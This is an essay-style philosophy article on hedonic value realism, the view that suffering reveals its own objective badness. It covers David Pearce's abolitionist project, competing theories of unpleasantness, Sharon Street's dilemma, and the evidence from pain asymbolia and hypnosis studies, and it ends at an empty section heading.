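# Hedonic value realism: does suffering reveal its own badness?

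## The claim, and the hope that rests on it

Hedonic value realism is the view that the badness of suffering and the goodness of pleasure are objective facts, which people know through the experiences themselves. On this view, someone in agony feels that it is bad, without having to infer this or be taught it. The view belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, because it makes a claim about what experiences contain, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about and whether any of them are true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and the British philosopher David Pearce as prominent advocates of hedonic value realism. His essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism* attacks a closely related view. Pearce draws great hope from hedonic value realism, because he thinks that if suffering makes its own badness plain to whoever suffers, a mind with enough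 intelligence and a full enough grasp of what others feel would want suffering to end.

### A burned hand

A cook rests her palm on a hot stove plate. The pain is in her palm and two of her fingers, it is strong, and it burns at first and later throbs. These features make up the pain sensation. The pain also feels bad to have, and that aspect of it is its unpleasantness. The two usually occur together, so it takes some effort to distinguish them, but each can occur without the other. Grief is unpleasant even though it has no place in the body and no burning quality, and pain sensation can occur without unpleasantness.

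Suffering here means experience that is unpleasant overall, whether bodily or emotional. The cook suffers that night, when the throbbing keeps her awake and she wonders whether she will hold a knife properly again. A runner whose legs ache on a morning she is otherwise enjoying feels something unpleasant but does not suffer.

The burn keeps the cook off work for a month, and to that extent it is instrumentally bad, meaning bad for what it brings about. Her pain may have been instrumentally good, because it made her snatch her hand away before the burn went deeper. Hedonic value realists claim that the unpleasantness of the pain is intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself, apart from its effects. They need not claim that this badness always outweighs other considerations. Philosophers call a consideration *pro tanto* when it counts to some extent for or against something, though other considerations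 may outweigh it. When a nurse cleans the wound, the pain counts against the cleaning, but she is right to do it because the risk of infection counts for more. Suffering may also warn people or build character, but this doesn't refute the realists' claim, because those effects can be weighed against the intrinsic badness without denying that it exists.

Moral realists hold that some value judgments are true independently of anyone's judgments or attitudes about value. Suppose the cook is a servant in a household, or a whole society, that considers servants' burns unimportant. A realist about suffering says that the household is mistaken, in the way someone can be mistaken about the boiling point of water. Moral antirealists deny that there are truths of this kind. Some of them, the nihilists, think nothing is good or bad at all, while others think things are bad only because people disvalue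 them. An antirealist may still dislike burns as much as a realist does, or more. The cook's pain depends on a mind, since it is a mental state, but the realist claims that, given the pain, its badness does not depend on anyone's opinion of it.

So a strong conviction about pain does very little to settle the dispute between the two camps. "If anything is intrinsically bad, pain is," Swenson (2006) writes in *Pain and Value*, adding that even a sceptic should accept the conditional. A sceptic can accept it and still deny that anything is intrinsically bad. Carlsmith makes a related point about pleasure. He readily grants that our convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong, and says the dispute is about where they come from.

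Realists disagree about what sort of fact the badness is. A complete description of the cook's accident could cover the damaged skin, the firing nerves and exactly how it all feels to her, without using any evaluative words. Naturalists about value think that if the pain is bad, its badness is already somewhere in that description, perhaps under another name. Non-naturalists think it is a further fact that no such description would include. Carlsmith draws the line between naturalism and non-naturalism at the divide between "is" and "ought", not at the edge of physics. Someone who believes that consciousness is more than physical can therefore still be a naturalist about value, because nonphysical consciousness would still be part of what *is* the case. Carlsmith counts both Rawlette and Pearce as naturalists, and Pearce calls himself one.

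Hedonic value realism is easily confused with hedonism about value, the thesis that only pleasure and pain (in the wide sense that includes joy and grief) have intrinsic value or disvalue. Hedonic value realism does not strictly entail that thesis. A person could hold that suffering makes its badness known in experience and also that knowledge or friendship is good in itself, on some other ground. In practice, though, advocates tend to accept hedonism as well. Carlsmith criticises an argument of this kind: people have special, direct access to the value of pleasure but to no other supposed value, so pleasure's is the only value they are justified in believing in.

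### Pearce's project and his claim

Pearce published his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, online in 1995. According to an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. Pearce proposes using biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, human and animal, which he calls the abolitionist project. He does not expect social reform to achieve this because, he argues, each person's moods fluctuate around a partly heritable level of well-being, which better surroundings cannot raise past a genetic ceiling.

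*The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of talks David Pearce gave at Oxford and elsewhere, describes three technical routes to ending suffering. The first is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits through implanted electrodes. The pleasure does not fade with continued use, but Pearce sets wireheading aside, at least for now, because uniform bliss leaves a person insensitive to what happens around her, and because wireheads do not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. The second is better drugs, which he treats as a stopgap. He prefers the third, rewriting the genes that set mood and pain, and he wants scientists to study people who already live near the top of the present human range.

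Pearce's goal is a different signalling system, based on what he calls "gradients of bliss". On his rough scale, human experience now runs from −10 to +10, with a hedonic zero that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. His engineered descendants might live between +70 and +100. They would still need a warning when they touched a hot stove, and a steep drop from, say, 95 to 75 could provide it while still feeling better than anything a person feels today. He has long expected the work to take centuries, with the last unpleasant experience on Earth perhaps occurring in some obscure marine invertebrate. In posts from 2026, he asks whether AI could help complete it this century. He thinks the technical obstacles look far less daunting than they did thirty years ago, but fears that the political ones will remain.

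None of this depends on moral realism. In the 2007 talks Pearce recommends the project to utilitarians, Buddhists, religious believers and people who value many things besides happiness. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019) he adds that orthodox materialists can support it too, whatever they think of his speculations about consciousness. An antirealist could support it simply because she wants suffering to end. Realism would add a reason to think that she is right to want this, and that minds very unlike hers would come to agree.

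Pearce's fullest recent statements of that claim are in two 2025 interviews. In May, in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, he told William Joy that experience of pain and pleasure "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value", and that value and disvalue are objective features of reality. He allowed that life elsewhere might see colours inverted, though he doubted it, but not that it could evolve an inverted axis of pain and pleasure. In September, in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he told Ludwig Raal that the axis "seems to disclose" the metric. He probably did not mean "seems" to express much doubt, because a sentence or two later he says that the badness of his agony is not an open question.

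The word "metric" claims more than that suffering is bad, because a metric has amounts. If pain and pleasure disclose one, then a cook who burns herself can learn from experience that the burn is bad, how much worse it is than a stubbed toe, and presumably how it compares with the pleasure of a good meal. Pleasure raises a problem for Pearce, a negative utilitarian, who thinks that preventing suffering is what matters and that happiness is at most a tiebreaker. He tells Raal that if suffering reveals its own badness, pleasure would seem to reveal its own goodness in the same way, and he calls this a critical challenge to his own ethics. He answers with the case of a city whose joy depends on the misery of a single tormented child, a trade he refuses to accept. This shows that he gives priority to suffering, but it doesn't explain why experience should be reliable about the badness of suffering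 and not about the goodness of pleasure.

He doesn't think that all experience carries value. He writes in 2026 that most of the possible felt qualities are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that natural selection "stumbled on" the axis of pleasure and pain and then attached it to everything else. He doesn't claim to have a finished account of how a feeling can have a norm built into it, and he tells Raal that this is the hardest part of the case. His own solution relies on a larger theory, which he offers as a conjecture, that experience is the inner nature of everything physical. Still, he thinks the claim about value bears on what advanced minds would do. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from a longer 2012 essay, he grants that benevolence and intelligence seem unrelated before one reflects on them, but he expects a superintelligence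 that could take up every sufferer's point of view to relieve all their suffering. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) takes a partly similar view, suggesting that understanding unfamiliar experiences should count as part of intelligence.

### From the feeling to the hope

Between the cook's hand and that hope lie five separate claims, which Pearce's own wording tends to run together.

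1. Unpleasantness is a felt quality. There is something it is like for the burn to be unpleasant, as there is something it is like to see red. Philosophers call such a felt quality a quale, plural qualia.
2. Whoever feels it is aware that it is bad. Pearce's term for this is "self-intimating": the badness makes itself known to the person who is in the state. Rawlette's version is that certain felt qualities simply are goodness and badness.
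3. That badness is objective. The cook's awareness is awareness of a fact, which would hold even if everyone, the cook included, judged otherwise.
4. The fact gives reasons to everyone. A reason that holds for all agents, whoever's interests are at stake, is an agent-neutral reason. Pearce gets here by denying that there is anything special about being him: if his agony is wrong, "it is wrong for anyone, anywhere".
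5. A mind that fully understood this would act on it. Knowing that the cook's pain is bad, and bad in a way that concerns everyone, such a mind would try to stop it.

A person can accept any of these and refuse the next, and philosophers have stopped at every point along the way.

- Before step 1: those who think that the cook's pain is unpleasant only because she wants it to stop.
- After step 1: Carlsmith, who grants the felt quality for the sake of argument and denies that awareness of it is awareness of value.
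- After step 2: an antirealist whom Pearce imagines in the interview with Raal, who agrees that the suffering feels bad to Pearce and denies that there is any objective fact of the matter.
- After step 3: the egoist, for whom the cook's agony is a real evil that gives a reason to the cook and to nobody else.
- After step 4: a defender of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that, with caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

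Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues up to step 4 and concludes that one has as much reason to promote another person's pleasure as one's own. Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, comes close to step 5 as well, because he holds that objective value by its nature attracts the will. Pearce accepts all five steps, and he told Joy that his claim runs counter to the orthogonality thesis. But his hope does not extend to digital computers, however clever they become, because he believes they feel nothing, and a machine that feels nothing never reaches step 1.

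Someone can also accept steps 3 and 4 without step 2. A non-naturalist can believe that suffering is objectively bad and gives everyone reasons, while thinking that people know this by reflection, as they might know a truth of mathematics, and that the cook learned nothing about value from the burn. But she gives up Pearce's distinctive claim that anyone who has been badly burned already has the evidence.

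## What makes an experience unpleasant

The first of the five claims, that unpleasantness is a felt quality, is a minority view among specialists. According to Brax's *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value* (2009), most philosophers who have written at length about pleasure since the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick think an experience is a pleasure because of some attitude the person has towards it. Most of this literature concerns pleasure, but its arguments generally apply to unpleasantness too. On the majority view, the cook's pain is unpleasant because she wants it to stop. Other philosophers think unpleasantness is an evaluation of the body's condition, or a kind of command.

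The choice matters to a realist because of an old question. Does the cook dislike her pain because it is bad, or is it bad because she dislikes it? If her dislike makes the pain bad, the badness may be something she adds to it and could not have discovered there.

### A burn, nausea and grief

Suppose that in a single year the cook burns her hand, spends a night being sick after bad oysters, and loses a close friend. On a felt-quality theory, these experiences share one feel, in addition to the burning, the churning stomach and the thoughts of her friend. Ben Bramble defends a "distinctive feeling" theory of this kind, and Rawlette defended another in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), which she submitted under the name Sharon Hewitt. She uses the example of disgusting food. A person can come to like such food while its saltiness, texture and smell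 stay the same, so she infers that the disgust was a further feeling that came along with them. She thinks the unpleasant element in disgust is the same quality that makes pain feel bad. On this account, the cook dislikes her pain because it has this shared feel.

Critics who raise the heterogeneity objection say they have looked for this quality and cannot find it. Alan Fuchs, whom Hewitt quotes, claimed that simple introspection reveals no element common to the sound of a rock band and the taste of a great wine. Critics would likewise expect the cook to find nothing that the three experiences from her bad year share once she sets aside the burning, the churning and the thoughts of her friend. J. C. B. Gosling added that people identify a sensation by its usual cause, by what it makes them feel like doing, or by what it resembles. He argued that none of these works for pleasure, because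 people enjoy almost anything, behave in no standard way when they enjoy it, and have nothing to compare pleasure with.

Brax replies that Gosling has shown only that pleasure is not a sensation like an itch, and that it could still be felt as a response to other experiences. He also points out that the heterogeneity objection requires the cook's three experiences to have nothing in common in how they feel, which is a much stronger claim than the undisputed one that they feel different. Hewitt adds that people notice contrasts in their experience more readily than constants, so they could easily overlook a quality that is present whenever they suffer. This is a fair point, though the same reasoning could excuse a failure to find almost any quality that is supposed to be constant.

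Shelly Kagan's comparison with volume is more convincing. A thunderclap and a soprano at full force sound nothing alike, and nobody can hear loudness apart from some sound, yet people plainly hear loudness. If unpleasantness is likewise a dimension along which experiences vary, it was a mistake to look for it apart from an experience's other qualities, much like trying to hear volume without a sound. Hewitt leaves open whether the shared quality is a component of experiences or a dimension of them.

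She also cites experiments in which the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues asked people to rate the pleasure or displeasure of two things in various combinations, such as sweetness with sourness, or tired legs with a tired chest, and then let them adjust one of the two. People tended to choose the combination with the highest sum of their earlier ratings. Later experiments set the discomfort of cold against the fun of a video game, and pain against money, with similar results. Hewitt thinks this makes a common felt dimension plausible, though she admits that it proves nothing. An attitude theorist would predict the same results, because strengths of liking and dislike also fall on a single scale. People can rank job offers consistently, for example, without supposing that the offers have a feeling in common.

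The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that grief and loneliness share some neural pathways with bodily pain, and that opiates, which dull pain, also relieve the distress of animals separated from their companions. This makes it more likely that the burn and the grief have something in common, but that could still be either a shared felt quality or the fact that we dislike both.

### Wanting it to stop

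Attitude theories answer the heterogeneity objection because the burn, the nausea and the grief have something in common, which is that the cook wants to be rid of each of them. Brax reports Chris Heathwood's version, on which a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if the person then desires of that very sensation, for its own sake, that it be occurring. For unpleasantness, the corresponding desire would be that it not be occurring. The phrase "for its own sake" is needed because the cook might want a harmless throb to stop only so that she can sleep, and that would not make the throb unpleasant. The desire has to be simultaneous because people often misjudge experiences in advance. Heathwood's example is someone who longs for a cereal he ate as a child and finds it far too sweet when he tastes it again.

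The British philosopher Derek Parfit preferred to speak of likings and dislikings. Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* quotes a manuscript in which Parfit says that people often mistake these for desires but should put them in a separate category. Desires can be about the future or things that may never happen, whereas what Parfit calls a hedonic disliking is a response to a present sensation. The disliking makes the sensation unpleasant, or is part of its unpleasantness.

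Attitude theories have some trouble with how people ordinarily explain wanting a pain to stop. The cook would say that she wants the pain to stop because it is unpleasant. If its unpleasantness just is her wanting it to stop, her explanation is circular. Brax suggests that attitude theorists can avoid this by distinguishing two attitudes. A basic dislike makes the pain unpleasant, and this explains a further wish to be rid of it.

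Brax also doubts that very young children and most animals, though they can suffer, have desires as elaborate as those in Heathwood's definition. Heathwood insists that they are capable of the relevant attitude, whatever it is, and Brax objects that this leaves the attitude unexplained. It could be a disposition to act, but people behave in all sorts of ways when they are enjoying themselves, and it seems possible to care about things without any disposition to act on them. Galen Strawson, for example, imagined "weather watchers", beings who cannot act at all but still hope for sunshine. If the attitude is instead a feeling, the theory is a felt-quality theory and faces the heterogeneity objection again.

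If the attitude lies outside the experience, two experiences could feel exactly alike although one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. Brax finds this objection decisive. Two people might jump out of a plane with the same racing heart and rush of air, yet one loves it and the other is miserable. It is hard to believe that the jump feels the same to both of them and that they differ only in what they think of it.

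His own theory is a compromise. He describes pleasures as "internally liked experiences", meaning that the liking is felt and is part of the experience the person likes. The experience of the burn would include a felt dislike of how the whole experience feels. This sounds circular, but he compares it to liking one's life when that liking is part of the life. On this theory, the skydivers' experiences do feel different, because one contains a felt liking and the other a felt dislike. The theory differs from Hewitt's in that a dislike is always directed at something, while the felt quality she describes need not be. But both theories make the reaction part of the experience, which becomes important in the argument with Sharon Street.

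Attitude theorists can be realists about the badness of pain. Parfit was one, and so is Thomas Nagel, who, as Skarsaune shows, describes pain as a sensation towards which people feel an involuntary aversion. On their view, the cook's dislike explains why her pain is unpleasant but not why unpleasantness is bad, and her opinion about that could be mistaken.

Attitude theories face a difficulty that Fred Feldman raised about pleasure. If a pain is bad because of an attitude outside the sensation, then the sensation is not bad in itself. One response is to count the sensation and the dislike together as the bad thing. Another is to say that something can be bad as an end because of its relations to other things, much as a person might treasure a ring for its own sake because her grandmother gave it to her. Brax thinks it better for a pleasure to include whatever makes it a pleasure, as it does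 on his own theory.

### Evaluations and commands

Other theorists hold that experiences have content. The cook's visual experience represents the stove as black and about a metre away, and can be wrong about either. On an evaluative theory, unpleasant pain represents a condition of the body as bad. David Bain has defended such a theory, as have Brian Cutter and Michael Tye. In the version by Tye that Brax discusses, an experience represents whatever it reliably tracks in good conditions. Pain tracks both damage to the body and the damage's tendency to do harm, and its unpleasantness is the representation of that tendency. A newborn can therefore suffer without having the concept of badness. On the question of priority, evaluative theorists say the cook dislikes her pain because it presents her with something bad.

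A realist about suffering, though, claims that the cook's *experience* is bad. The damage is certainly bad for the palm, and even an antirealist can agree that burns impair how hands work. But that doesn't show that the experience is bad, because a representation need not share the features of what it represents. An X-ray of a broken wrist, for example, is not itself broken. Hewitt makes a similar complaint about a theory of Hilla Jacobson's, on which pain is objectionable because it represents a bodily state as bad. The theory leaves it unclear why having such a representation should itself be bad.

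A theory built around bodily damage also has trouble explaining grief, and more trouble explaining moods that have no object. P. W. Nathan, whom Hewitt quotes, reported that electrical stimulation of parts of the temporal lobes could make patients feel dread although they could not say what they dreaded. Timothy Schroeder's theory, which Brax also discusses, explains grief better. It holds that displeasure represents a drop in the satisfaction of a person's desires, relative to what the person expected. But such a drop matters because of what the person wants, so a realist who adopts this theory faces the difficulty about attitudes again.

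*Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis deposited in 2016, defends the Self-Experiential View, that pleasant experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good. By the same reasoning, the cook's pain is unpleasant because she experiences the pain, and not only the burn, as bad. This view avoids putting the badness in the wrong place because the evaluation is of the experience itself. It is close to what hedonic value realists want, provided that the experience is accurate, but experiences can be inaccurate, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

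Brax has a more general worry about theories of this kind. If a feeling represents something only because of what usually causes it, any feeling could have played the role that pleasure does. If it represents something because of how it feels, the theorist still has to explain that feel.

Imperative theorists such as Colin Klein, Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think that unpleasant experiences have the content of a command. Information that her hand is damaged would not by itself move the cook to do anything about it, and Ned Block has objected to Tye that representation alone does not motivate. A command fits better with the way pain makes people snatch their hands away. The command might be about the body ("protect this hand") or about the experience itself ("let there be less of this"), and only the second kind seems to fit grief.

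An imperative theorist can be a realist about the badness of suffering. But commands are neither true nor false, so if the burn's unpleasantness is only a command, the cook does not learn from it that anything is bad. She is moved to act, but that doesn't mean she has good reason to. Imperative theories are therefore the least helpful of the four to Pearce.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, argued in 2006 that pain does not help the realist on any account of what pain is. By realism she means the view that some truths about value hold independently of *all* our evaluative attitudes, including unreflective reactions such as an urge to get away from something. She targets the claim that realists find easiest to defend, that a person's pain is a reason for that person to do something about it. If realism fails there, she thinks, it will also fail for the claim that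 one person's pain gives reasons to others.

1. Either a negative, unreflective reaction to a sensation is necessary for the sensation to be a pain, or it is not.
2. Suppose it is not. Then someone could have a pain and enjoy it.
3. The realist would have to say that this pain is still bad, and that the person who enjoys it still has a reason to stop it.
4. That is very hard to believe, so the realist should say that the reaction is necessary.
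5. But then a pain is bad only because, among other things, the person reacts to it in this way.
6. The reaction is an evaluative attitude, a primitive way of taking something to be bad.
7. So the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes, and realism about it is false.

To support the third and fourth steps, Street imagines a patient whom a miracle drug causes to enjoy the sensation in his broken leg. Healing would end the sensation, and it seems right for him to count that as a small drawback. It seems perverse to tell him that he ought to be rid of a sensation he enjoys. Street also has an evolutionary argument against realists who are willing to say this anyway.

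The sixth step is easiest to accept if the reaction is something other than a feeling. Korsgaard (1992), a Kantian, takes that view in *The Sources of Normativity*. She holds that pain is the perception that one has a reason to change one's condition, not the reason itself. Its painfulness lies in pains being "sensations that we are inclined to fight". Her evidence is that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps. Neither changes the sensations, she says, so the painfulness cannot have been in them.

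This argument assumes that there was nothing to feel besides the sensations. When the cook lies down, the heat and the throbbing may be just as strong as before, even as the unpleasantness fades. A felt-quality theorist would expect this, because on their theory the unpleasantness is felt in addition to the heat and the throbbing.

The philosopher Austen Clark argues for a similar conclusion in more detail in "Painfulness Is Not a Quale". Hewitt sets out Clark's two tests for a quale. It must be able to recur in different sensory episodes, and what makes two episodes share it must not be definable in terms of behaviour or function. Clark thinks painfulness fails the second test because it involves aversion, which is a matter of what a state disposes a person to do. Two people could have sensations that are alike in every felt respect and find them unequally painful because their preferences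 differ. He concludes that painfulness is a relation between a sensation and a person's motives.

Hewitt accepts Clark's tests but objects to how he applies them, because he never considers that there might be something it is like to be averse to a sensation. Pain might require a felt quality of badness as well as aversion. Or the aversion that matters might be a felt aversion, which could not be defined by its effects on behaviour. She favours the second possibility.

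### Feeling and behaviour coming apart

Her answer to Street uses the same reasoning. Antirealists divide the experience of pain into a sensation and a reaction to it. They correctly note that the sensation alone is not bad, and conclude that the badness of the whole depends on how people react. But they overlook that the reaction may be a felt quality that is bad in itself. Hewitt grants that the cook's pain would not be bad without this quality, but the quality's badness does not depend on any further reaction to it or judgment about it.

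The realist can answer both halves of the dilemma. If "pain" means only the pain sensation, she never claimed that the sensation was bad, so she can agree that Street's patient has nothing bad in his leg. If "pain" includes the reaction, its badness depends on the reaction in the way that a delusion depends on beliefs. Nobody could be deluded without having beliefs, but whether someone is deluded is not a matter of opinion.

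The argument now depends on whether the reaction is actually felt, and Hewitt gives several cases in which feeling and behaviour don't match. In an imaginary case, a woman smiles when someone pricks her with a pin and asks for more, though she is desperate for it to stop and cannot make her behaviour show it. In a real case, C. W. Sem-Jacobsen, who stimulated patients' brains through implanted electrodes, had a patient who smiled and laughed when he stimulated a supposed pleasure region, but who one day grew angry, said that she was "fed up" and denied enjoying it at all. In people with a severed spinal cord, a leg may pull away from something harmful, in a way that can look deliberate, although the person reports no pain.

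These cases are not equally strong. Sem-Jacobsen's patient is only one person, and she may have stopped enjoying something that she had enjoyed earlier. The spinal reflexes show that a leg can withdraw without pain, but Clark could reply that by aversion he means a disposition of the brain, such as a readiness to plan an escape. Hewitt anticipates this reply by describing a man who is paralysed and so severely mentally disabled that he has no grasp of cause and effect and therefore cannot plan anything. He could surely still suffer, as could a newborn baby. This is her best case because it removes both the behaviour and the planning, and few people would doubt that the man can be in agony.

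She concedes that even this is not conclusive. William James thought that emotions are awareness of the body's responses, so perhaps feeling pain as bad is just feeling one's muscles tense and teeth clench. She responds by citing an experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline. The injection changed their mood only if the situation was at least slightly cheerful or irritating, so bodily arousal alone was not enough. However, the other factor might have been how people interpreted the situation, not a special quality of feeling.

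Skarsaune offers another reply to the dilemma, one that does not require a felt-quality theory. He argues that Street's description of the reaction covers four different things: a felt dislike, a motivation to make the sensation stop, a belief that one has a reason to stop it, and a belief that it is bad. The first half of the dilemma looks so unattractive because pain without any dislike is hard to believe in. But when realists accept that a reaction is necessary, Street treats them as accepting that the sufferer must take the sensation to be bad. Taken literally, that cannot be a condition of pain, because animals without concepts feel pain. Felt dislike may well be a condition of pain, but realists such as Parfit and Nagel never said that the badness of pain was independent of felt dislike. They claim it is independent of beliefs and judgments, so someone in pain who judges that his pain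 isn't bad is, rare exceptions aside, mistaken.

Street could insist on her own definition of realism, which counts the dislike as an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune admits that she can define the word as she likes, but says he knows of no realist theory that her argument would then affect. On this point he and Hewitt clearly have the stronger argument. Pain cannot be bad without a reaction, but this does not show that its badness is a matter of opinion.

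An antirealist can give up the dilemma without giving up antirealism. She can agree that the cook's suffering includes a felt aversion and still ask why that feeling should be bad, whatever anyone thinks of it, when the feel of red is not. Hewitt allows that the feeling that leads people to avoid things might have been an arbitrary one that happened to take on that role. She doubts this, because someone who saw red where others see yellow could still recognise bananas, while someone who had pleasant feelings about everything harmful would not go on behaving as before. She calls this an intuition and admits that she has no detailed theory behind it. Even if it is correct, it shows only that the feeling is well suited to making creatures avoid things, and an antirealist can accept that without granting that the feeling is bad.

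## Pain that does not bother the person who has it

Street's patient, whose miracle drug makes him enjoy the sensation in his broken leg, is imaginary, but neurologists have described real people who seem to feel pain and not mind it. Some philosophers conclude from these cases that pain is not bad in itself. Whether the cases are a problem for hedonic value realism depends on what the patients have lost. They are compatible with realism if the patients feel the pain sensation without any unpleasantness, but they are a problem for it if the patients feel everything the cook felt when she burned her hand and are indifferent to it.

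### Patients who smile at a pinprick

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who had difficulty understanding speech, injured herself, and barely reacted to painful treatment. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp from dull all over her body but did not recognise anything unpleasant in a painful stimulus. The examiners pricked her, pinched her and struck her with hard objects, but she never tried to get away. Another of their patients laughed, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out further. Schilder and Stengel named the condition asymbolia for pain, and philosophers now usually call it pain asymbolia.

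The indifference goes beyond pain. Stengel later studied a man who recognised a noise as a lorry's horn but did not react, and the lorry almost ran him over. Another patient pricked herself and jammed objects into her eyelids.

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes the most carefully selected group. The researchers accepted only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, perceived pain normally, and reacted inadequately to it anywhere on the body. Six people met these criteria. The researchers applied heat and heavy pressure, bent joints too far, squeezed calves and tendons, and pricked and pinched the skin. They also threatened the patients with slaps and punches and brought needles towards their eyes. Nobody winced or got angry, and some patients laughed. Their hearts still beat faster and they still sweated,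 as is normal. Outside the laboratory, their failure to pull away sometimes led to serious injury.

All six patients had damage on one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right. The extent of the damage varied, but it always included the insula, an area of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. Berthier and colleagues suggested that this damage had cut the sensory areas off from the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion. A patient would then feel a pinprick without the distress that normally comes with it.

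The team also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength and asked when the shocks became painful and when they became intolerable. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports the results. On average, the patients first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps, against 3.9 for five people without the condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between painful and intolerable was over 600 per cent greater in the patients. They seem to have recognised pain at roughly the usual point and then tolerated far more of it. But with only three patients and five controls, the test could easily have missed a real difference in threshold. It is also odd that the patients ever found a shock intolerable if nothing about it bothered them. Perhaps a strong enough shock is hard to bear because of its intensity alone, or perhaps some unpleasantness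 remained, as the philosopher Thomas Park believes.

### Doubts about the case reports

Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers. He thought the clinical reports showed "incontestably" that pain can occur without painfulness, but Griffith and Kind reexamined the reports and found them much less clear. When Schilder and Stengel pricked a patient's left hand, they asked her the leading question of whether it hurt. She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it really was and that perhaps her heart hurt, and she touched her chest. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that asymbolic patients perceive pain normally. Schilder and Stengel described ten patients in 1931, two of whom remembered someone inflicting the pain but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report by Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman, two patients insisted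 that a pin did not hurt even when it drew blood.

Many of the patients also had trouble with language. Five of the ten from 1931 recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from a general difficulty in understanding words. If a patient doesn't fully understand the word "hurt", her reports are weak evidence of whether something hurts. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably not a single condition. They compare it to muteness, which can result from damage to the brain's language areas or from removal of the larynx, so a doctor who doesn't know the cause can't conclude much about what is wrong.

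These doubts are enough to refute Grahek's "incontestably", but they weaken the more modest claim that some patients felt pain sensation without unpleasantness less. Strokes and tumours often harm neighbouring areas that do different jobs, so a language problem alongside asymbolia need not be its cause, and Griffith and Kind accept that a few patients had little or no language trouble. In *Pains that Don't Hurt* (2014), the philosopher David Bain adds that asymbolic patients, unlike people born without the capacity for pain, felt it normally for years before their illness and seem to understand the concept. He counts people as asymbolic only if they say they feel pain. This is reasonable, but it means that the remaining patients' agreement that they feel pain is partly a result of how he selected them. Bain calls his conclusions tentative because the detailed case studies are old and few,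 and they contain exceptions. One of Berthier's patients reacted to threats he could see, and one of Stengel's grimaced.

The link between asymbolia and insula damage is also uncertain. Berthier and colleagues' patients were still in the acute phase after their strokes, and the damage often reached beyond the insula. Feinstein and colleagues, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, say that no study has replicated Berthier's finding. Other studies of people with insula damage found raised pain thresholds in some and heightened sensitivity to pain in others. Feinstein's patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions that scientists associate with the emotional side of pain, and could still be distressed by pain. Even so, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review from 2025, lists asymbolia among the effects that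 insula damage can have. Researchers have published about 30 cases. A German review, *Pain asymbolia*, suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors assume, but this is a guess, since no one has looked for it systematically.

### Turning the unpleasantness up and down

Hypnosis allows a better-controlled comparison, because the same person can rate the same painful stimulus before and after a suggestion. Suppose the cook volunteers to hold her hand in painfully hot water for a minute. She rates the pain's intensity and its unpleasantness from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most intense pain sensation or the most unpleasant feeling imaginable. She gives 7 for intensity and 6 for unpleasantness. The experimenter then hypnotises her and suggests that the heat will bother her less. In equally hot water, she still gives 7 for intensity but only 3 for unpleasantness. After the opposite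 suggestion, she gives 7 and 9. If the experimenter had asked only "How much does it hurt?", her answer might well have fallen and risen too, and nobody could have told whether the burning or the unpleasantness had changed.

The cook's numbers are invented, but Rainville and colleagues (1997) set out to produce the same pattern in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, they chose highly hypnotisable people, who put one hand in water at either a neutral 35°C or a painful 47°C while a scanner measured blood flow in the brain. Hypnotic suggestions changed how unpleasant the heat felt without changing its perceived intensity. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal part of the brain, changed with the unpleasantness,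 but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives much of the information about touch and the location of stimuli, did not.

In a companion experiment, whose abstract appears on the website of the International Association for the Study of Pain, ten volunteers received suggestions about the intensity of the pain instead, and this time activity in the primary somatosensory cortex changed. The researchers concluded that the two regions are relatively specialised, one for the sensory side of pain and one for its unpleasantness. The ratings reported in *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation* are consistent with this conclusion. In two of its three experiments, people trained in hypnosis changed their ratings of unpleasantness largely independently of their ratings of intensity.

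Surgery provides some older support. In work published in 1962, the surgeons Foltz and White destroyed tissue in patients' anterior cingulate, and the patients afterwards found pain less unpleasant. The 2025 review likewise states that damage to this region weakens the emotional and motivational side of pain but leaves intact the ability to tell where the pain is and what kind it is.

The volunteers scanned in the hypnosis experiments were unusually responsive to suggestion, and they may have rated the pain as less unpleasant because the experimenter had just suggested it would be. The change in brain activity makes it less likely that they were only being obliging. Still, a drop in unpleasantness from 6 to 3 leaves some unpleasantness. The experiments are good evidence that unpleasantness can vary while intensity stays the same, but they don't show that a strong pain sensation can occur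 with no unpleasantness at all. Asymbolia remains the main evidence for that claim.

### Unpleasantness that the patient cannot place

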